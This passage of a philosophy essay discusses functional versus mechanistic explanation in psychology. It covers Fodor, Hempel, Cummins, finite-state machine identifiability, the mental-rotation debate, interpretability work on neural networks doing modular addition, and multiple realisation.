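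Understood this way, the phrase is less of an excuse. A theorist who uses it to explain away a failed prediction is claiming that something went wrong in the mechanism, and examining the mechanism may show that nothing did. Phase one therefore depends on the phase-two account in a way that the 1965 essay did not discuss. For most psychological laws, though, nobody can yet examine the mechanism.

Philosophers still disagree about whether these laws can do what Fodor wanted. Stephen Schiffer argued against him that nobody can make adequate sense of the qualification. Fischer, reviewing their exchange, concluded that it left both positions substantially intact. The 1994 article argues that Fodor's analysis of such laws does not solve the problems that Hempel and the philosopher Ronald Giere raised for them.

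Devitt had a different complaint, that appealing to levels is too easy. Whenever a good scientific theory has no place for something people ordinarily believe in, somebody can rescue the belief by saying the thing belongs to a different level. He thought such a rescue should meet two requirements. The higher-level account must explain something the lower-level theory doesn't, and the things it mentions must depend on lower-level things. The bell table seems to meet both. It shows what the relay box and the arm box have in common, which neither wiring diagram does, and the state of each box depends on the position of its parts.

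Devitt criticized a more ambitious view. By the 1980s Fodor held that psychological laws are about the content of thoughts, such as what a person believes, while the mechanisms beneath them are computations that respond only to the form of mental symbols. Devitt argued that this view met neither requirement. It also differed from Fodor's 1965 account, which described the mechanism in terms of the nervous system. In the later view, the mechanism one level down is usually a computational process, which nerve cells carry out at a still lower level.

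Another question is why the special sciences should have laws of their own at all. In *Special Sciences* (1974), Fodor argued that psychology need not reduce to physics, because a single psychological kind may correspond to many physical kinds. In 1997 he asked why, if physics is complete, there is anything except physics. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, finds two answers mixed together in Fodor's work. One is roughly that we could not know or express these laws by doing physics, and the other is that the laws are independent features of the world. Loewer considers the second answer immensely implausible, but the two-phase account does not need it. An engineer could in principle derive the bell table from the wiring, and the table would still be useful to people who want to know when the bell will ring.

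### Hempel's use of "functional"

Hempel wrote about functional explanation too, but he meant something else by it. In *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959), he discussed explanations that account for a trait by what it does for the system that has it. An anthropologist might explain a ritual by saying that it holds the community together. Applied to Fodor's car engine, the argument would go like this:

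1. The engine is running properly.
2. It runs properly only if something lifts the valves at the right time.
3. A camshaft would lift the valves at the right time.
4. Therefore the engine has a camshaft.

It doesn't follow that the engine has a camshaft, because an electromagnet might be lifting the valves. It follows only that something in the engine lifts them. The argument would be valid if only a camshaft could lift valves. Hempel concluded that an argument of this kind shows only that the system has at least one of a group of equivalent traits. It could not have been used to predict the particular trait it was supposed to explain.

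A phase-one theory doesn't make this mistake, because it explains why the bell rings and doesn't try to explain why the box contains a relay. It is "functional" in that the theorist identifies a state by its causes and effects. L₁, L₂ and L₃ do not assume that ringing is good for the box. Fodor does use "functional analysis" for asking what a camshaft contributes to an engine, which is closer to Hempel's topic, but he never suggests that this contribution proves that the engine has a camshaft.

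Still, Hempel and Fodor both noticed that knowing a thing's function doesn't tell us what the thing is. Hempel treated this as a flaw in arguments that claim to explain why a trait is present. Fodor concluded that phase one is not enough on its own, and that we have to examine the mechanism to find out what the thing is.

### The theoretician's dilemma

If internal states only connect stimuli with behaviour, a law that connects the two directly may seem simpler. Clark Hull asked why anyone should use several equations to get from observable conditions to observable results if one would do. B. F. Skinner argued that if the first link in a causal chain determines the second and the second determines the third, a law must connect the first with the third, so the psychologist can leave out the second. Hempel turned their challenge into what he called the theoretician's dilemma, which concludes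 that a theory's terms are unnecessary whether or not they connect observations. If they do, a direct law could replace them, and if they don't, they serve no purpose.

Hempel's introductory example was the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. The rule has exceptions, since some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so we can state this law without the term. We can just as easily describe the bell box without mentioning states, since "The bell rings whenever the previous press was silent" correctly predicts every ring after the first press.

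In these cases we can use things we can observe to define the hidden quantity or do without it. Often this is impossible. Even then, a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953 shows that theoretical terms are in one sense dispensable. Suppose a theory uses both observational and theoretical terms, and we can mechanically check whether a term belongs to one group or the other, whether a sentence is an axiom, and whether a step in a proof is valid. Then there is another theory that uses only the observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences.

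To construct the new theory, we list everything that the original theory implies and keep the theorems that contain only observational terms. We want these to be its axioms. But there has to be a mechanical way to recognise an axiom, and if a sentence isn't on an endless list, we could search forever without finding that out. Craig's solution was to rewrite the theorems in a redundant form. For example, we can write the fifth theorem five times, joined by "and". To check whether a sentence is an axiom, we count the repetitions and look only at that place in the list.

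This is a clever result in logic, but nobody would want to use the new theory. Axioms are normally a short list from which everything else follows, but here every observational theorem is itself an axiom in one wording or another. The list is infinite even when a short one would be enough. Craig said that such axioms don't simplify anything or give genuine insight. Suppose an observer of the bell box notes once a second whether someone has pressed the button. There are 1,024 possible histories for ten seconds and more than a million for twenty. Craig's method would supply axioms for each, while the table needs only four entries.

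Hempel answered that the dilemma falsely assumes that the only purpose of a theory is to let us deduce some observations from others. Theories should also be economical and suggest new ideas, and Craig's replacement fails on both counts. Hempel's most interesting argument was that we also use theories to draw conclusions that are only probable, as many scientific explanations do. For example, when we explain Johnny's measles by his exposure to his sister, the law we rely on gives only a high probability that an exposed child will catch the disease.

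Hempel illustrated the argument with a deliberately simple theory whose theoretical terms are "white phosphorus" and "ignition temperature". According to this theory, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than that. No observation follows deductively from any other in this theory, because the five signs are only necessary conditions, and something could have all five without being white phosphorus. Craig's method would therefore produce a replacement with no factual content. But a chemist who finds a lump with all five signs can reasonably infer that it is probably white phosphorus, and so predict that it will catch fire in air warmer than 30 °C.

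A critic could reply that we could get the same prediction just by adding an observational law that lumps with these five signs usually catch fire. But before anybody has warmed such a lump, the main reason to believe this law is the theory about white phosphorus. Psychology probably depends on such inferences even more than chemistry does, since the signs of a motive or a memory are rarely conclusive.

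Hempel and Fodor also gave similar accounts of what it means for postulated states to exist. For Hempel, saying that an organism really has the drives or habit strengths postulated by a theory of learning amounts to saying that the theory is true. Fodor likewise took a theory's success as evidence that its states exist, but he added that facts about the nervous system can count against them. In the bell box example, the single relay counted against the theory with 101 states. If those states had been only a convenient way of predicting rings from presses, the relay would have been irrelevant.

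Looking at a relay is an observation like any other, so Craig's method applies to it as well, as Hempel could have pointed out. But the theory would then no longer be only about presses and rings. It would also include the phase-two account, which is a claim about what the states are in this box.

In this essay, Hempel used a general picture of theories in which special sentences connect a theory's own terms to observation. By 1969 he found this picture misleading, though "not strictly untenable", as Lutz quotes him in *On Hempel on Hempel*. Even without that picture, the bell table would be more economical than a list of a million histories.

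### When a law is what needs explaining

The American philosopher Robert Cummins had no quarrel with postulating internal states. His objection was to the idea that laws explain. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues that a law only describes what happens and leaves open why or how it happens. One of his examples is Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off:

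λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

With the wavelength λ in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), n = 3 gives 6,562, a red line, and n = 4 gives 4,861, a blue-green one. Finding lines at these wavelengths confirms the formula, but nobody thinks the formula explains why they are there.

Cummins thinks that laws in psychology are usually like this, and that psychologists acknowledge it by calling them effects. In the McGurk effect, people who watch someone speak hear the consonant that the speaker's mouth appears to be making. If somebody mishears a consonant this way and asks why, citing the McGurk effect doesn't help, because the effect is what they are asking about. Cummins says the same of the law of effect. If a pigeon pecks a key more often after getting food for it, the law only restates this in more general terms. Defenders of Hempel's model admit that Balmer's formula doesn't explain the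 lines, and they have looked for a test that separates it from laws that do explain. Cummins suspects that they haven't found one because the two don't differ.

The thermometer example shows how serious the problem is. Suppose we replace Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation with the single law that the column in a mercury thermometer always drops and then rises when someone plunges the thermometer into hot water. Together with the fact that someone has just done this, the law entails what happened. It also seems to meet the four requirements about as well as the original did, since it mentions no particular thermometer, is true and is easy to test. But it leaves us as puzzled as before. The original explanation was good because it included the fact that the glass warms up before the mercury, and an explanation can meet all four requirements without including anything of that sort.

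Cummins also denies that being able to predict something means being able to explain it, or the reverse. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries, and he says that Newton's explanation did not improve those predictions. We understand why a falling leaf swirls, but we have no hope of predicting its path. Someone with a Turing machine's complete table can explain everything the machine is able to do, but may be unable to predict what it will do next without knowing its initial state.

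This last example applies to the bell box. A person who has the table but doesn't know whether the box is in A or B can't predict whether the next press will ring the bell. A defender of Hempel can reasonably answer that she is missing condition C₁, and that she can derive the result once she learns it. Hempel and Oppenheim required only that an explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had taken account of all its premises in time. Still, the example shows that we can explain what a machine can do without being ready to predict any particular thing it does.

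Cummins thinks the main job of psychology is to explain such abilities, or capacities, including how people see depth and learn languages. A psychological law holds only for a special kind of system, because of how that system is made and organised, whereas everything obeys the basic laws of motion and no special organisation explains why. Nobody would want a set of axioms for everything the liver does when they could find out how it works. Cummins proposes breaking a capacity down into simpler ones and showing how they combine, as on an assembly line where workers make a finished product by each doing one easy task.

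It is not clear that any of this counts against a phase-one theory. "The bell rings on every second press" is an effect in Cummins's sense, but Fodor too thought that regularities in behaviour need explaining, and he said that a phase-one theory explains them by postulating internal states. The bell table breaks down the box's capacity much as Cummins recommends. The box can ring on every second press because it can change when someone presses the button, keep the change until the next press, and ring in only one of its two conditions. Niels Bohr explained Balmer's formula in a similar way in 1913. He proposed that a hydrogen atom has a series of internal states and produces the spectral lines the formula describes when it drops from a higher state to the second lowest. He also said what he thought the states were, namely orbits of an electron.

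Cummins's objection does apply to the separate entries in the table. L₃ is true of this box because of how someone wired it, so L₃ is itself an effect that needs explaining. The relay explains it, but Fodor had already said that phase one leaves out this part of the explanation.

A more worrying possibility is that postulated states are like the "dormitive virtue" in Molière's joke, in which doctors say opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to put people to sleep. That objection would be fair if someone postulated state B only to explain one ring. But in the table, state B also explains why the press before the ring was silent and why the press after it will be silent, however long anyone waits between presses.

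We can also use the table to work out what would happen in conditions that haven't arisen. According to Salmon, this is one thing that distinguishes a law from an accidental truth. It may be true that no solid gold sphere weighs more than 100,000 kilograms, but somebody with enough gold could make one. It is physically impossible to make a sphere that heavy from enriched uranium, because its critical mass is only a few kilograms.

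On its own this doesn't answer Cummins, because effects support some claims of this kind too. Balmer's formula implies where a line for n = 50 would be. But an effect usually supports fewer of these claims than its explanation does. We can't use a tide table to work out what the tides would be like if the moon were twice as far away, but we can use Newton's theory. Similarly, suppose a jolt moves the bell box from state B back to state A. The rule that the bell rings on every second press doesn't imply whether we should start counting again after the jolt. The box's table implies that the next press will be silent and the one after it will ring, because it doesn't matter how the box got into state A.

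Spence and Lippitt's experiment with the Y-shaped maze tested a claim of this sort. The theory that the rats remembered where the food and water were predicts that hungry rats will turn one way and thirsty rats the other. A count of the rats' earlier runs gives no reason to expect this difference. The theory also implies that a rat that went left because it was hungry would probably have gone right if the experimenters had deprived it of water instead.

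We cannot learn from the bell table which jolts would put the box back in state A. We need to know the mechanism to work that out. The prediction about what happens after the jolt also depends on having postulated the right states. A theorist who postulated different states that fitted all the ordinary presses equally well might make a different prediction about the jolted box, and more ordinary presses would not settle which theorist was right.

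## Can behaviour alone show which internal states a system has?

For machines as simple as the bell box, mathematicians can say exactly what an observer could learn from presses and rings. The box is a finite-state machine, meaning it has a limited number of states, and its present state and the next input together determine its output and its next state.

### The smallest machine

Suppose an observer knows how the box would behave after any sequence of presses, however long. A box that has been pressed once and a box that has been pressed three times will respond in the same way to whatever anyone does next. The same is true of any two odd numbers of presses, and of any two even numbers, so all possible histories fall into two groups.

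Any machine that behaves like this must have at least two states. If it were in the same state after one press as after two, it would behave the same way from then on, and the box doesn't. Two states are also enough, because we can treat each group as a state and read the rest of the table off the behaviour. So every two-state machine that behaves like the box has the same table, except perhaps for the names of the states. By the same reasoning, the complete behaviour of any finite-state machine determines the smallest machine that could produce it.

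It doesn't show that the real machine is the smallest one. Here is a box with four states:

| State | If someone presses the button | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No ring | 1 |
| 1 | Ring | 2 |
| 2 | No ring | 3 |
| 3 | Ring | 0 |

If nobody presses, the box stays in the same state. Starting from state 0, it rings on every second press forever, so nobody can distinguish it from the two-state box by any sequence of presses. States 0 and 2 correspond to state A, and states 1 and 3 to state B. The two-state table is therefore an accurate but incomplete description of this box, as it was of the rotating arm with twelve positions.

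Whether the extra states matter depends on what can happen to the box besides presses. If states 1 and 3 each ring the bell through a separate wire, and the wire for state 3 breaks, the box will ring on every fourth press. Any machine that does that needs at least four states. A two-state box with a single wire to its bell would stop ringing if that wire broke. The break therefore reveals a difference that ordinary presses never show, as the power cut did with the relay and the rotating arm.

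### When nobody knows how many states there are

No one can observe complete behaviour, since it includes infinitely many sequences. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward F. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. For example, an observer who keeps pressing and refutes the theory that the bell stops for good after a hundred presses hasn't yet ruled out the theory that it stops after two hundred.

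Knowing a limit on the number of states changes this. If a machine with m states and a machine with n states ever behave differently, they will do so on some sequence of at most m + n − 1 inputs. The theory with 101 states and the theory with two should therefore disagree by press 102, and on that press one predicts a ring and the other predicts silence. An observer who starts the box in state A, knows that it has no more than 101 states and considers only presses could stop after 102 of them. But she can't learn the limit from presses and rings alone, and might have to open the box to find it. Even then the limit may not be much use, since a box with two buttons has more than 10³⁰ possible sequences of 102 presses.

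Moore also proved that an experiment can destroy the evidence it was meant to collect. Suppose a box has a red button, a green button and three states, X, Y and Z. Red rings a bell only in state X, and it sends Y and Z to the same next state. Green rings the bell only in state Z, and it sends X and Y to the same next state. Someone with two identical boxes in the same unknown state can identify that state by pressing red on one and green on the other. Someone with only one box may never find out. If she presses red and hears nothing, she knows the box was in Y or Z, but no later test can show which, because both lead to the same state. Psychologists have a similar problem, because once a person has seen a puzzle, they can no longer test how that person responds to it for the first time.

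### Two ways to multiply

Unlike the bell box, which has to store something between presses, a machine that multiplies can return to its starting condition after each problem. If we count only the states that carry over from one problem to the next, the smallest machine with the same behaviour has a single state, however the original multiplies. The states that would interest a psychologist arise and disappear while the machine is working out an answer, so this count leaves them out.

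Cummins compares two such machines. One uses the method that children learn at school. To work out 12 × N it multiplies N by 2 and by 10 and adds the results. The other adds N to itself until it has twelve of them. They give the same products, but their times should differ. Suppose that one addition takes a millisecond, and that the school method takes five milliseconds for each digit of the multiplier:

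| Problem | School method | Repeated addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × N | 5 ms | 2 ms |
| 12 × N | 10 ms | 12 ms |
| 24 × N | 10 ms | 24 ms |
| 99 × N | 10 ms | 99 ms |
| 100 × N | 15 ms | 100 ms |

These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The machine that uses repeated addition will take about twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, however fast it is. The other machine will take about the same time for both, and will slow down only when the multiplier gains a digit.

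When a multiplier takes longer on large numbers, Cummins calls the delay an incidental effect, a by-product of how the machine does its job. Such effects may have little interest in themselves, but they can decide between theories that predict exactly the same answers. They also help when the predicted answers differ so slightly that experimental error could explain the difference. Cummins mentions a proof by Paul Smolensky and two colleagues that for any sentence-analysing program written in a certain programming language, there is a neural network that produces the same analyses. The program and the network would still have very different incidental effects.

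Cummins then describes a machine that multiplies by a quicker method, calculates how long repeated addition would have taken, and waits until that much time has passed before it answers. He admits that it might be very hard to tell from the machine it imitates. An experimenter might expose it by disabling the timer without disabling the multiplication, or by trying enormous numbers, for which calculating the delay might itself take noticeable time. The figures in the table would also expose an imitator that used the school method, because it would need five milliseconds for 2 × N and so could not answer in two, but they would not expose one built from faster parts.

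Response times therefore rule out some accounts of a system's internal states, but not all of them. If we count response times as part of behaviour, the cheat and the honest machine still behave the same way. We usually have good reason to ignore the cheat, because an animal that already has the answer seldom gains anything by waiting.

### Turning shapes in the mind

Psychologists tried to use response times this way in a long dispute about mental imagery. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made from cubes and asked whether both drawings showed the same object or one was a mirror image. When the objects were the same, the time people took to answer rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, as if people were turning one of them in their minds at about 60 degrees a second.

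Imagery theorists took this as evidence that people turn something like a picture, which passes through the positions in between. Their opponents thought that the mind stores an abstract description, made up of propositions about an object's parts and how they fit together. The dispute was only about whether the mind uses picture-like representations, and the opponents didn't deny that people experience images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes this conscious experience from the representations that theorists postulate.

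Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz argued that a description theory gives no reason to expect gradual turning. Turning a description upside down should be especially easy, because it only requires swapping left with right and top with bottom, but people take longer to mentally turn something 180 degrees than 45. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, replied that a picture theory gives no reason either, because a computer can turn a stored picture 180 degrees in one step as easily as one degree. Both theories must also assume that the mind turns things a little at a time.

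Anderson then gave a general proof. A theory has to specify what the mind does with its representations as well as what they are like. Let E be the process that turns a stimulus S into a picture, T the process that transforms the picture, and D the process that produces a response from it. The response to S is D(T(E(S))). Now let f translate pictures into descriptions without losing any distinctions, so that f⁻¹ can translate them back. A description theory can then use these processes, where d is any description:

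E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(d) = f(T(f⁻¹(d)))

D\*(d) = D(f⁻¹(d))

The translations cancel, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S))), and the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. The processes they describe also have matching steps, so if each step takes as long as its counterpart, the theories predict the same response times too. That may require the description system to have faster basic operations, but Anderson thought too little was known about physiology to rule this out.

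There is often a shorter way than translating back and forth, which seems like a great deal of work. In Anderson's example, people saw a tilted letter, such as R, and decided whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored R. In the description theory, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles of its main points, and each small turn changes only some of the angles. In both theories, a letter that is further from upright needs more turns.

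By Fodor's standards, these may not be rival phase-one theories. Each state in one has a counterpart in the other with the same causes and effects, so the grid and the list look like two realisations of the same functional states. Anderson agreed with people who feel that the distinction becomes almost meaningless when the operations match so exactly, and he concluded that only decisive physiological evidence could establish whether the representation is a picture. Fodor would have assigned that question to the phase-two account.

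In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) answered that Anderson's theorem didn't support his conclusions. He alleged, among other fallacies, that Anderson had assumed a reversible translation between the states of rival theories. Kosslyn and Pomerantz's comparison of a map with a chart of the distances between cities shows why this matters. As Anderson noted, nobody can recover north and south from the chart. Someone who had memorised only the chart couldn't say which of two cities was further north, so a simple quiz would distinguish her from someone who had memorised the map. Anderson's proof explicitly requires a translation that preserves such distinctions, so it doesn't show that any two theories can mimic each other. He did, however, think it generally accepted that propositions could capture everything in a picture.

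Hayes-Roth also denied that a description theory deserves equal belief just because it can accommodate results that support an image theory. This seems right in general, since a theory that predicts a result usually deserves more credit than one adjusted afterwards to fit it. But Anderson had a good answer in the case of rotation, where the prediction came from the extra assumption about small steps. The rule would matter more if description theorists had to make a new adjustment for every experiment. Zenon Pylyshyn also criticised the proof, and Anderson replied to both men in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

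People in imagery experiments could also have cheated as the multiplier does. As Cummins explains, some theorists suspected that they were estimating how long it would take to turn a real object and matching their response times to those estimates. One way to check is to test for what Pylyshyn called cognitive penetrability. If people's times change when their beliefs about an object change, for example when they are told that it is heavy and hard to turn, then the times aren't just a by-product of how the mind stores shapes. In the task that Shepard and Metzler set, though, people only had to judge whether two objects were the same, so they had little reason to delay an answer they already had.

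### Two networks that add

Researchers can sometimes check a neural network's answer to every possible question and also look inside it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do modular addition, in which counting restarts from zero at a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Their networks used 59 instead of 12, which gives only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so Moore's worry about untried inputs doesn't apply because anyone can try them all.

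They looked closely at two networks. One was a standard transformer, a type of network whose attention mechanism let it multiply numbers representing its two inputs in this task. The other had constant attention, so it could not do this. In training, both learned to represent the input numbers as points around several circles, like the hours on a clock face. The two networks then processed these points differently.

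The standard network used a method that Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It adds the angles that represent the two numbers, as we add three hours to ten o'clock and get one o'clock. Adding angles using their coordinates requires multiplication.

The other network used a method called the Pizza, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock, the points halfway between 1 and 3 and between 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2. The point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three halfway points lie on the line that runs from 2 to 8 through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum from the line nearest the halfway point. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

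This method has a weakness. If the two numbers are opposite each other, the halfway point is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both end up there, although their sums are different. The weakness shows in the scores that a network gives to the possible answers before it picks the highest. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, a single circle gives these scores:

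Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between one number and the next, which is 30 degrees on a twelve-hour clock. The Clock always gives the right answer a score of 1. The Pizza gives it 0.97 when the inputs are one hour apart, 0.26 when they are five hours apart and 0 when they are opposite. The network still gets the answers right because it combines circles that order the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When the researchers left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right.

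The scores of the network without working attention depended strongly on how far apart the inputs were, while the standard network's scores did not. With one circle isolated at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the first network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Someone who saw only the final answers would have missed all this. But the scores are outputs too, and like response times for the multipliers, they can distinguish procedures that give the same answers. The researchers also measured how sensitive each score was to small changes in the numbers representing either input, which requires access to the network's internals. The Pizza treats both inputs alike, so the two sensitivities should match, and in the network without working attention they almost always did.

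Zhong and colleagues then trained many more networks with different amounts of attention. Among those that used circles, the ones with little attention mostly learned the Pizza and the ones with more mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. Some may have mixed the two. But only about 34 per cent of the single-layer networks that learned the task met the researchers' criterion for using circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those methods for later study.

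Later work has made the contrast between Clock and Pizza less clear. Yip and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that the units in a Pizza network together do something like estimating the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that networks which seem to use different methods all carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. If they are right, this includes Clock and Pizza. The scores still differ, but whether the differences show two methods or two versions of one method depends on how finely we describe the steps.

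### Is the simplest theory the right one?

Fodor preferred the simplest of the theories that fit the same behaviour. This works well against the theory that the bell will stop after a hundred presses, which needs 99 more states and explains no additional observations. But choosing the simpler theory still assumes something about presses that haven't happened. Some printers stop after a set number of pages, and nobody could tell this from the pages they had printed before stopping.

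Simplicity is also a reason to attribute two states rather than four to a box that rings on every second press. This does no harm if we only want to predict the ringing, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know what happens when a wire breaks.

With the multipliers, it is hard to say even which theory is simpler. Repeated addition needs only one operation and very short instructions. The school method needs a memorised table of products but takes far fewer steps when the multiplier is large. A psychologist who preferred the shortest instructions would predict that children work out 24 × N by adding N twenty-four times, and would be wrong about most children who have learned the school method. Anderson called parsimony an unfortunately subjective concept, although he hoped that parsimony and efficiency together might show whether people store pictures and words in one code or two.

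The adding networks suggest that simplicity depends partly on the mechanism. Most people would find the Clock simpler, since they use it to work out when a meeting will end. The Pizza is easier for a network without working attention, because its units can compute absolute values but have no easy way to multiply two inputs. Fodor said that facts about the nervous system can rule out a phase-one theory. Facts about a network's parts can also change which of the remaining theories we should expect to be true, before we look at any of the network's scores.

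## Is a functional explanation incomplete until the mechanism is known?

In 1965 Fodor held that a phase-one theory alone is an incomplete explanation. Nine years later, in "Special Sciences", he argued that a description of the mechanisms alone may be incomplete too, because one functional kind can be realised in many different ways. Some philosophers have since used multiple realisation to argue only that neuroscience can't replace psychology, while others have used it to defend the stronger claim that psychologists needn't know any neuroscience.

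### Money

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. Suppose a silver coin and a cheap alloy coin each buy one loaf. People who have both will tend to spend the alloy coin and keep the silver one, so soon most of the coins in circulation are alloy. Fodor didn't need this law to be exactly true, since any true generalisation in economics would make his point.

Every payment is a physical event, and Fodor accepted that it obeys the laws of physics. But payments need not have anything interesting in common physically. One person hands over a string of wampum (shell beads that some Native American peoples made), another a dollar bill, and a third signs a cheque. A single physical description of all payments would be a long list joined by "or". To support a law, the list would also have to cover every kind of money that people could have used but never did.

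Fodor doubted that such a list could appear in a law of physics. Plenty of things have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about them as a group. He also denied that joining two laws with "or" makes a third. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat. It is true, but not a law, that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

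In general, suppose a science such as economics has a law that S₁ brings about S₂. To reduce this law to physics in the strict sense, we need one physical kind that always goes with S₁, another that always goes with S₂, and a physical law connecting them. If S₁ and S₂ have many realisations, the best we can get is this:

S₁ ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

S₂ ↔ P₁\* or P₂\* or … or Pₘ\*

Physical laws may connect each item in the first list with some item in the second, and so explain every individual case. But if Fodor is right, no physical law describes what the cases have in common. Economists could treat each physical sort of money as a separate kind, but then they would have no general law about money.

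Fodor thought psychology was probably in the same position. A nervous system may achieve the same psychological end by different neurological means, and a machine with no nerve cells may achieve it too. He presented this as a likely empirical result and said his reasons were not "knock-down".

### Jade

In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim used multiple realisation to argue against Fodor. His best-known example, summarised in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025), is jade. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and are both tough but have different structures. Suppose a jeweller finds that fifty pieces of jade all crack at about the same temperature. If all fifty were jadeite, she has little reason to expect the same of nephrite. Kim thought that functional kinds with varied realisations have the same defect. If pain is one sort of physical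 state in people and a quite different one in octopuses, a discovery about human pain may be no evidence about octopus pain. There could then be laws about human pain and laws about octopus pain, but no laws about pain as such.

This is awkward for Fodor because Kim uses Fodor's own premise that a long list of physical kinds joined by "or" can't support laws. If something is money exactly when it belongs to one of the kinds on the list, it is hard to see how money can support laws when the list can't.

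Fodor had already given part of his answer in 1974. Any two things, however physically different, share indefinitely many properties, and he saw no reason why some of these could not appear in laws. When he replied to Kim directly in 1997, he denied that pain is like jade. Only jadeite and nephrite can be jade, whereas on a functionalist view, being in pain means being in a state with a certain role, and there is no fixed list of things that could fill that role.

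Egan's *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms* describes two similar objections, from Lawrence Shapiro and Colin Klein. Shapiro argued that if two devices do a job in much the same way, they aren't really different realisations. If they do it in very different ways, the only generalisations that cover both will be "numbingly dull", such as that mousetraps catch mice. Klein observed that metalworkers can make steel less brittle by tempering it, but almost nothing they know about brittle steel applies to brittle glass.

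These examples show only that some discoveries don't carry over from one realisation to another. Whether a generalisation carries over depends on why it holds. People spend the alloy coin because they would rather keep the one they value more. This reason doesn't depend on silver, so we can expect the same behaviour with other kinds of money, as long as people have a similar choice. Without a reason of this kind, Kim's caution seems right. A psychologist who finds that people forget a list at a certain rate should not assume that octopuses do too, even if both have something we could properly call memory.

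### Explanations with gaps

In 2011, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued against the independence of psychology in another way. They held that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, or descriptions of mechanisms with gaps still to fill. In a post about the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini called them "elliptical mechanistic explanations". Hempel had said much the same about the remark on melting butter, but he thought the missing part was a law. According to Barberis, Piccinini and Craver challenged the idea that functional and mechanistic explanation are distinct kinds because the two must be distinct to be independent.

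They considered three sorts of functional analysis. The first, task analysis, breaks a capacity into simpler capacities, as when we explain how a child does long division by saying that she can multiply, subtract and copy numbers. If the simpler capacities belong to parts of the system, the analysis already describes those parts, although it doesn't identify them. If they belong to the whole child, the analysis seems to make no claim about parts. According to Weiskopf's reconstruction in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Craver worries that in such cases we can't tell whether the analysis describes how the child actually divides or only one of the many ways she might.

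Fodor described analysis by internal states in 1965. A theorist who says that the bell box is in state B might mean that something inside the box is in a condition that will make the next press ring, even if the theorist has no idea what that something is. Or the theorist might mean only that the table gives the right predictions. In a passage that a commenter quotes under Weiskopf's post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, Piccinini and Craver say that an analysis which makes no commitment about components can no longer be distinguished from a model that merely predicts.

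Piccinini and Craver's third case is the diagram of boxes and arrows. Some theories of the mind have a "belief box" and a "desire box", which hold representations of how things are and of how the person wants them to be. In *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Povich explains their argument that any mechanism that does what these boxes do must tell the two kinds of representation apart and transform each in the right way. The diagram therefore rules out some mechanisms, and in that sense gives information about the real one. For Piccinini and Craver, the component that corresponds to a box can be spread across the brain and have no clear boundary, as long as researchers can reliably detect it.

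The three cases rely on much the same reasoning, which we can set out in steps:

1. A functional analysis explains behaviour only if it describes what actually produces the behaviour.
2. What produces the behaviour is a mechanism, made of parts and their activities.
3. So a functional analysis that explains behaviour describes a mechanism.
4. It doesn't say what the parts are made of or how they are arranged.
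5. An explanation that leaves this out is incomplete.
6. So a functional analysis is an incomplete description of a mechanism.

Most critics can accept step 1 of Piccinini and Craver's argument, and step 2 is easy to accept if we use "part" as loosely as Piccinini and Craver do. The conclusion depends on step 5. Without it, we can conclude only that a functional analysis describes a mechanism in abstract terms, and an abstract description needn't be unfinished. A map of the London Underground leaves out the depth of the tunnels, but passengers don't need that to work out where to change trains. Mechanists themselves distinguish a "sketch", which lacks relevant details, from a "schema", which leaves out only irrelevant ones.

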